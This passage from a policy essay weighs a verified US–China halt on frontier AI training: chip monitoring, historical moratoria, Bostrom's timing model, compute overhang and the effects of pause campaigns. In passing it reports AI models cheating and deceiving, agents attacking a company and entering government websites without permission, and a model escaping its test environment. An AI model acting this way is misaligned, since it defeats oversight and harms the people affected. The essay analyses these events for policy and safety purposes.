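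Armed forces may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. The draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which could make it easier to cheat there. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic about verifying some kinds of agreement but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for AI in weapons. A halt to frontier training would be easier to check than such rules if it included military training runs.

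### How many hidden chips a deal could survive

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more permissive plan, *AI 2040*. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to sites that both countries audit. Development continues under a shared limit that rises over time, then stops for several years once models match the most brilliant humans.

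In Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that a cheating government would use the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous AI it could. These figures come from *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan.

MIRI would not accept so many hidden chips. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100s, the hidden 1.5% would be 75,000, enough to exceed MIRI's training limit in under four hours. The AI Futures Project tolerates this because it calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and it hopes to have made AI safe by then.

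That calculation depends heavily on how much research slows down when compute is scarce. If progress were proportional to compute, a project with 1.5% of the chips would need 67 years to make a normal year's progress. If progress grew only with the square root of compute, it would need about eight years. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its modelling of secret projects as a "current best guess", which is reasonable, but a government relying on it would be risking a great deal.

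The AI Futures Project also wants to modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. Racks of chips running a model mostly need to send and receive text, while training a large model usually requires them to keep exchanging large updates to the weights. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast cables between racks and limit the speed of the others. If a model had a trillion weights of one byte each, a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would need 28 hours to send a full update. The same connection could carry more than a million words a second.

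These limits might only slow training down, because a developer could compress the updates or send them less often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* also suggests that a developer could use monitored chips to generate practice attempts and a few hidden chips to train the model on them. Phones and laptops are a smaller worry for now. The largest successful training run spread across scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

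Alexander says the monitoring technology is one to two years away. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed to a halt sooner, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while. Inspectors can check fairly easily that a data centre has no power, so governments could verify this kind of halt with very little new technology. But they would have to give up most existing AI services as well as frontier training, which makes them much less likely to agree.

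### Whether the United States and China would agree

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also attributes China's closeness to distillation, along with talent and loopholes in export controls, although Anthropic wants tighter controls and so has a reason to emphasise the loopholes. On these estimates, the United States would have little time to negotiate if it stopped alone.

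Alexander thinks China might welcome a deal because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, whereas the United States would lose its lead. American officials would also worry that inspectors could learn enough to help Chinese companies, which is why so much of the technical work is about protecting secrets.

China's public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while using chip restrictions to hold it back. Both objected to a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Their objections are good evidence that China would reject an agreement that kept the present export controls,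 but little evidence of how it would view a halt that bound both countries equally.

In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that China's leaders would never take the danger seriously. But it did not commit the government to anything, and a country that planned to race could also have published it.

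The planned incident hotline between the two governments is more practical. Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the steps governments could take now to prepare for a treaty. But officials would hear only what the other side chose to report, so a hotline could not replace inspections.

A deal would face obstacles in Washington as well as Beijing. Even a US president who took AI's dangers more seriously than Trump does could not impose one alone. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Congress controls the money, and that private companies own the laboratories and data centres and could go to court.

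### Three earlier halts

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous work before, with very different amounts of checking:

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Who checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | American, British and Soviet test explosions | 34 months | Each side, with its own instruments | The Soviet Union announced that it would resume |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | 7 months | Nobody officially | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
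| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US funding for work that might make certain viruses more dangerous | 38 months | The agencies that paid for it | The government adopted a review process |

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a halt between rivals. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring posts could detect most nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but nobody built the network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections on their territory held up arms control during the Cold War.

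On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because the Soviets did not try to hide it. They must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force, and an AI company could prepare for the end of a halt in the same way. People also argued over what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists carried out dozens of tiny nuclear experiments that their government did not count as tests, and a developer might similarly argue that an experiment was not really a training run.

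Verifying a halt to AI training would probably be harder than verifying the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or scatters radioactive dust that other countries can detect, while a training run leaves less evidence outside the data centre. Even with nuclear tests, detection had limits, and the partial ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The superpowers did eventually accept intrusive inspections, in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so the moratorium is too pessimistic a guide to what governments might agree to. But that treaty came 29 years after the moratorium began, and many people in the AI debate expect to have less time.

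The recombinant DNA moratorium began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody inspected their laboratories. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions but still ruled out some especially dangerous experiments.

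The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is an encouraging example of self-restraint, but the scientists involved were few, published their work and mostly depended on public grants. They had little money at stake and only had to wait a few months. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have promised investors enormous profits. The moratorium also did nothing to stop governments working in secret. In the same decade, the Soviet Union set up a hidden programme to engineer dangerous microbes as weapons.

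In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for 10 of them. The pause was easy to enforce because the government could withhold the money, but it did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. Withholding grants would not stop AI companies that raise their own money. The 2014 pause is a better model for a national AI pause that lasts until a regulator has rules, which a government could enforce by withholding licences or access to chips.

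None of these halts combined a rival that might cheat, a large commercial industry and work that outsiders could not easily detect. An AI treaty would face all three, and nobody has tried a halt under those conditions, so the precedents show neither that it would succeed nor that it is impossible.

### A trial inspection between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar technical dispute by experiment. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they argued about how to measure explosions in each other's territory. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. They ratified the treaty two years later.

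The United States and China could test verification methods at data centres long before either agreed to a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial audits limited to the largest clusters, in which inspectors might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. A tougher trial would let the host try to cheat. Each country could open one data centre, let the other install monitoring taps, and secretly schedule a few forbidden training runs among months of ordinary work. The visitors would report what they thought they had found, and the hosts would check whether any secrets had leaked.

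If the visitors caught nearly all the forbidden runs, raised few false alarms and learned nothing valuable, the claim that nobody can verify a halt would be hard to defend. If they missed many of the runs, supporters of a treaty would have to rely on switching chips off instead. Each government could also hide 1,000 chips in its own country and see whether its investigators found them, which would test whether they can detect clusters that satellites may miss.

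A trial would be a weaker test of enforcement, because the hosts would have agreed to the cheating and nobody would have to punish it. Enforcement would face a harder test when inspectors first accused one of the two governments of a real violation. If that government opened the site and shut down the project, its rival would have a much better reason to keep its own chips idle.

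## What extra time is worth and what happens when a pause ends

Even if the United States and China agreed to a halt that inspectors could verify, somebody would still have to do something useful with the time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thinks there was no good answer in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment felt to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

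Current models can do all of these things, sometimes without anyone asking them to. A researcher can catch a model cheating, change its training and check whether it still cheats. That is why Amodei now expects that an extra year or two would let researchers achieve a lot. He also wants the public to have time to decide how people should use the technology.

But the abilities that make a model worth studying also make it dangerous. Researchers learned a great deal from the Hugging Face agents because those agents attacked a company. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which some people believed that an advanced enough AI could endanger humanity even from inside a sealed test environment. If they are right, the better models that people want to wait for would already be dangerous by the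 time anyone could study them.

A halt now would partly avoid this problem, because researchers could spend years studying existing models, but it is uncertain whether their findings would apply to much stronger ones. Nora Belrose argued in the same debate that theorising about AI before there were interesting systems to test had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that the early theorists had got some things right and had roughly foreseen the direction of later research.

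Some of the work does not depend on better models. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that adequate information security could take years to build, and that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come. He thought even decades might not be enough. A pause of a year or two could therefore be long enough to protect model weights from theft but far too short to solve alignment.

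### Weighing a year's delay

The value of a delay is the AI risk it removes, minus the benefits people miss and any other harm that occurs during the delay. Carlsmith makes a rough version of this comparison for people now alive. With slightly different figures, if advanced AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, a year's delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.76 percentage points.

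This overstates how many lives delay would lose, because AI prevents no deaths if it kills everyone. If there is a 50% chance that it does, a year's delay would lose only about 31 million lives on average, and the break-even point falls to 0.38 points. A safe superintelligence would also need time to develop treatments and get them to patients.

Other simplifications make delay look less harmful than it is. The sum leaves out the poverty and illness that AI might relieve among people who would survive the delay, and any war or pandemic that safe AI might prevent. It also counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child, and gives no weight to people not yet born.

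Waiting also has risks that come from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) separates the danger of running a model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan points out that a pause stops only the second danger, because people go on using existing models and each month of use brings another chance of disaster. Extra time therefore does not reduce risk by itself. If researchers learned nothing during a pause, they would face the same dangerous steps afterwards, and the world would have been exposed to the risk from existing models for longer.

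### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. Never building superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

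People could also launch it later. Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, then calculates which launch date gives people the most years of life. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk is greater than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that the launch would go well. These are some of the best waiting times he found:

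| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

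The results depend heavily on Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers much too high. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, lowering the death rate to 0.76% raises the best wait in Bostrom's model from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

If the aim is humanity's survival, the wait should be longer still. Replacing the death rate with Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe makes the best wait about 29 years. Binder made a similar calculation earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

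Bostrom's more detailed model lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then slows sharply. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years. That roughly halves the risk, so people who started at 50% would launch with about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

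Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers would normally need another five years to build advanced AI, the best option in many versions of his model is to build it as fast as possible and then pause before wide use. This is almost the reverse of what PauseAI wants. Bostrom cautions that the models alone don't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. For example, a pause that exempted national security could push AI research into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it.

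In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about the far future. He thinks it also ignores most of what people want apart from their own long and pleasant lives. He expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for a substantial chance of an AI apocalypse. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

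A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, but it might be part of a more complicated view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and denies that the risk of extinction should carry extraordinary moral weight in decisions about AI.

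Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of the exercise, but his calculation leaves out something important even on its own terms. He notes in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years would be about as good as doing nothing. Hardly anyone would accept that, even among people who care only about those now alive.

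### Why a late month may be worth more

Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project would rather save the delay for late in AI development, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter models can help with alignment and government. It notes that capping AI research at a constant share of compute would add most of the extra time earlier, while models are still relatively weak.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a numerical example based on the AI Futures Project's 18-month period between fully automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. Because AI speeds up its own development, the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half only three. Gan assumes that those last three months contain three-quarters of the danger, which makes them, on average, 15 times as dangerous per month as the first 15.

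A government could easily miss a three-month window. The AI Futures Project recommends slowing down sharply once AI can fully automate coding, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that a government that planned to wait until then might change its mind, or that developers might pass the next milestone while it was still debating whether AI had reached this one. Some members think slowing down sharply today would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them want a moderate trial slowdown now to give officials some practice.

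In the group's example, a well-run risk cap lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, which suggests how much a slowdown might achieve. The group chose these numbers "for the sake of example" rather than deriving them from an experiment or a statistical model, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

They also aren't really an estimate of what time alone would achieve, because the cap would reward safer designs and closer monitoring as well as delay. A plain pause might achieve much less.

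If the estimate were even roughly right, though, slowing down would easily be worthwhile. A fall of 35 percentage points is about 46 times the 0.76 points needed to justify a year's delay in the rough calculation for people now alive, so the delay would still be worthwhile if the AI Futures Project had overestimated the fall by a factor of 40. It would not be worthwhile if safety research hardly reduced the risk at all.

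### How anyone would know that time was helping

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. To get a figure for the models, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would account for the whole fall from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan derived this estimate from the AI Futures Project's guess, so it cannot be evidence for that guess.

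The time needed depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator limits monthly risk and allows at most a year's delay, which would give developers 30 months in total. In Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17 months to make the final model safe enough. If the research were half as productive, the lab would need 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up one of the two limits.

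Researchers could get better evidence by deliberately hiding faults in models. One team would train several models to have secret goals or to cheat in particular situations. Other teams would have either two weeks or three months to find and fix the faults. If the teams with three months found and fixed many more, that would be direct evidence that extra time helps.

It would be even more useful to know whether lessons from one model make the next one safer, since Amodei and Gan both rely on the assumption that they do. A company could test this by saving its current safety methods before a pause. When training resumed, it could use the old methods on one copy of the new, stronger model and the improved methods on another. If the second copy misbehaved no less than the first, researchers would have learned about old models during the pause without making new ones safer.

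Real delays could also provide evidence. Anthropic could record which problems its staff find during the six-week delay it announced in November, and how many of those would otherwise have reached customers. To test security, companies could hire hackers to try to steal a model's weights before and after a pause. But a fall in reported misbehaviour would prove little, because a more capable model may be better at hiding it. Planted faults have the advantage that somebody already knows what the inspectors should find.

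Even good tests might not settle how large the remaining risk is. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. After five straight passes, someone who first thought the two equally likely would be only 64% confident that the system was the safer one. Bostrom concludes that decision-makers should let the launch date depend on test results instead of fixing it in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people stop waiting when a system keeps passing.

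### What builds up during a pause

If a pause stops training but nothing else, chips and better methods accumulate until it ends. This is the overhang that Belrose feared. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate, developers would have about six times as much hardware after a two-year pause (2.5 × 2.5) and nearly 100 times as much after five years. If training methods also kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, hardware and methods together would give developers about 56 times as much effective computing power after two years. That figure is probably too high, because researchers would have fewer large models to test new methods on.

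These chips would exist without a pause, but when one ended, developers could start using them all at once and skip the gradual series of models that Belrose wanted researchers to learn from. The jump might be smaller than the hardware figures suggest. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so six times would make it about two and a half times as fast. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train new models with them, although they would still need many to run existing ones.

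PauseAI would pause improvements in AI hardware too, and would not allow training to resume until people knew how to do it safely. But if factories kept making today's chips, the total would still rise, so governments would have to limit production as well. The safety condition helps only if the pause ends as planned. Overhang is most dangerous if an agreement collapses before anyone knows how to make AI safe, and that is when governments would be least able to enforce any condition.

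If the pause did end in an orderly way, governments could raise the limit on training in steps, so that developers followed much the same path, only later. Gan shows that extra hardware could then make development safer. If compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, a lab that starts a year late can keep its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the lab's services over five years. These results depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's other assumptions, and they require someone to stop the lab from using its spare compute to go faster.

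Growing hardware could also end an agreement early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country that has halted and a rival that starts six months behind and secretly continues. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have more chips while the leader's models had stayed the same. The leader would have less time to notice the cheating and respond, so both countries would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

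The exact dates depend on how much Gan assumes each country values the agreement. But the basic problem would affect any deal that froze capabilities and let chips accumulate, including the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to "dry tinder", because they could allow extremely rapid progress if the deal broke down. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the United States and China would lose their chips if the agreement failed, so neither could gain much by breaking it to race.

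Governments would need to prepare in advance to destroy the chips, since they would have to do so when they trusted each other least. Destruction would also make hidden chips much more valuable. If both countries destroyed every chip that inspectors knew about, a country hiding the 1.5% that *AI 2040* predicts they would miss could own most of the working AI hardware. Limiting chip production from the beginning would make cheating less tempting, because a country that kept using its declared chips would gain less from a secret reserve.

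## What calls for a pause have changed so far

No government has started an AI pause, so none has had to manage the end of one. But people have been calling for a pause since March 2023, and if the signalling view is right, those calls should have had some effect by now. They could have changed what the public thinks, what governments do or how fast companies develop AI, and a call might easily affect one of these without affecting the others. Good evidence of an effect would be a politician or executive citing the call as a reason for acting, or a change that nothing else at the time explains well.

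### After the 2023 letter

As far as outsiders can tell, the letter slowed nobody down. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada 13 days before the date on the letter, and he announced it publicly in July. OpenAI came closest to complying. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months. But he never gave the letter as the reason, and he complained that it lacked technical nuance.

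The letter did get attention. That same week, a reporter at a White House briefing asked about Yudkowsky's TIME article responding to the letter.

The clearest effect on policy was in Brussels. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a letter in response. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for the most general models and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a world summit. They ignored the pause itself and asked for something milder, much as the signalling view predicts.

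Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI's risks. The British government had published a relaxed AI policy in the same week as the pause letter, but by early June it was planning the summit. Something seems to have changed its mind in those ten or so weeks, and the letter is only one possible cause. In the same period, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three executives then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak responded publicly. The pause letter may have made it easier for all of them to speak up, but nobody can show that it did.

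Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified to Congress beside Altman in May, and Bengio and Russell testified in July. Senators discussed a pause, though Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, thought the rest of the world would not wait. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, counted the hearings and the summit among the letter's successes. But ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing products in history, and Congress would probably have questioned its makers without the letter.

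Some of these gains did not last. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit dropped "safety" from its title. The European rules for general-purpose models stayed in place and began to apply in August 2025.

### What polls show about the pace of AI

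Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter came out between those two surveys, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The later figures are better evidence of the effect of campaigning. Concern was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so two years of protests and open letters did not noticeably increase it.

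Other pollsters have asked more directly about the speed of AI development. They include Gallup, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Pollster and date | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Supporting or opposing a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
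| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keeping safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Waiting to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe (or never building it), or building it as fast as possible, among other options | 64% wait or never, 5% fast |
| Pew, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too fast or too slowly | 63% too fast, 2% too slowly |

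Poll results depend partly on how the question is worded. YouGov's questions about a pause in April 2023 found 58% to 61% in favour, and Rethink Priorities thought its own figure was lower because its wording was more neutral. Gallup's question tied faster development to fewer rules, which made speed less attractive. None of these questions asked people to give up a specific benefit, such as a better medical AI next year, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not vote on that basis.

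Still, hardly anyone wants AI to go faster, however pollsters word the question. Pew's 2026 survey came five months before the Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement, so the AI company leaders who asked for a slowdown that autumn were taking a view the public already held. Their calls did not create this opinion, though they may have made politicians take it more seriously.

### Whether extreme demands help moderate ones

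Experiments on the radical flank effect are only modestly encouraging for campaigners. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate activist group, plus a description of a second group in the same movement, which the researchers made more or less radical. People supported the moderate group more when the second group was radical, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

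However, radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, not a radical agenda. PauseAI makes an extreme demand but holds peaceful, legal protests. If the result carries over to AI, demanding a total halt would do little by itself to make inspections look moderate. A few activists outside PauseAI have gone further, by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices or going on hunger strike outside Anthropic's, but these tactics are still far less radical than those in the experiments.

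Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth, but without a control group the researchers could not be sure that the protest was the cause.

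Both studies measured support for organisations, but a politician may like Friends of the Earth without voting for its policies. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI campaigns. The closest evidence from Washington is discouraging. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", although he rejects a pause and should look moderate next to Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban with prison sentences. The president's supporters seem either not to have noticed the contrast or not to care about it.

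### The nuclear freeze campaign

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a popular demand that governments never adopted. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like a pause on AI training, a freeze would have stopped further building but let each side keep what it had. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. The freeze was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that year it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

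Congress responded more cautiously. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after amendments had weakened it. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

Even so, several scholars think the campaign made a difference. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that it helped push Reagan into opening talks on long-range weapons in 1982. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the wider peace movement much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. Congress also limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range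 missiles, which went further than a freeze.

It is unclear how much of this the campaign caused. Reagan himself hated nuclear weapons, and the 1987 treaty might never have happened without Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians absorbed the freeze movement by offering it weaker measures, after which it lost momentum. The same could easily happen to the AI campaign, since a politician can now support auditors instead of a pause.

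The freeze also had two advantages that a pause on AI lacks. Its supporters could threaten to vote members of Congress out, and Congress paid for the weapons. Members who wanted fewer missiles could refuse to fund them, as they did with the MX. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to get the same result. The 1987 treaty came seven years after Forsberg's proposal, and many people who want an AI pause think they have less time than that.

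### The 2026 calls and the Hugging Face attack

Much more happened in 2026 than after the 2023 letter, but it is hard to separate the effect of the calls from that of the Hugging Face attack. One approach is to look at the reasons people gave or journalists reported at the time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic asked for an option to slow down or pause | AI might soon build its own successors |
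| Late July | More than 1,000 employees asked for tools to pace AI | Automated AI research and competition |
| August | OpenAI halted frontier training for two weeks | A model escaped its test environment |
| 12 September | Amodei called for a slowdown | AI was improving AI, and the Hugging Face attack |
| Late September | OpenAI halted training again and held back a model | Agents exceeded their instructions, and the model fell short on safety |
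| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord | A run of safety failures |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed its next model | A "higher standard of safety", with no incident behind it |

Accidents explain OpenAI's decisions best, and the company might have made them even if it had no interest in pause campaigns. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company stopped frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped. OpenAI stopped again in September after disclosing that agents had, among other things, entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

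Amodei also attributed his change of mind to events. Brittney Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that in his September essay he dismissed the 2023 letter as premature and credited the two developments in the table. Nothing he wrote suggests that campaigners influenced him, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't, because executives rarely credit campaigners for changing their minds.

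Some of the concern predated the attack. Anthropic asked for the option to pause seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) casts doubt on that call because Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier. The company had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, Fortune (2026) reports. The employees' statement appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but people at rival companies probably needed longer than that to agree on a text and collect more than 1,000 signatures. The attack may have persuaded more of them to sign.

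The calls more clearly influenced what people proposed to do about the danger. In July the employees asked for tools to "pace" AI, and in the same week Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). By the next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was asking for "responsible pacing". The attack gave leaders a reason to act, and people inside the industry had already given them the word "pace", which demanded less than "pause".

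Amodei's essay also drew a specific promise from a rival. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported the same day that Altman had called Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators a great idea and written that "we will do the same." Altman said OpenAI had been discussing a slowdown for weeks, so he may already have been ready to agree. Still, he named the proposal and accepted it within hours, which is better evidence of a call's effect than any company's response to the 2023 letter. Musk replied only that "Dario is right."

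### The White House Accord

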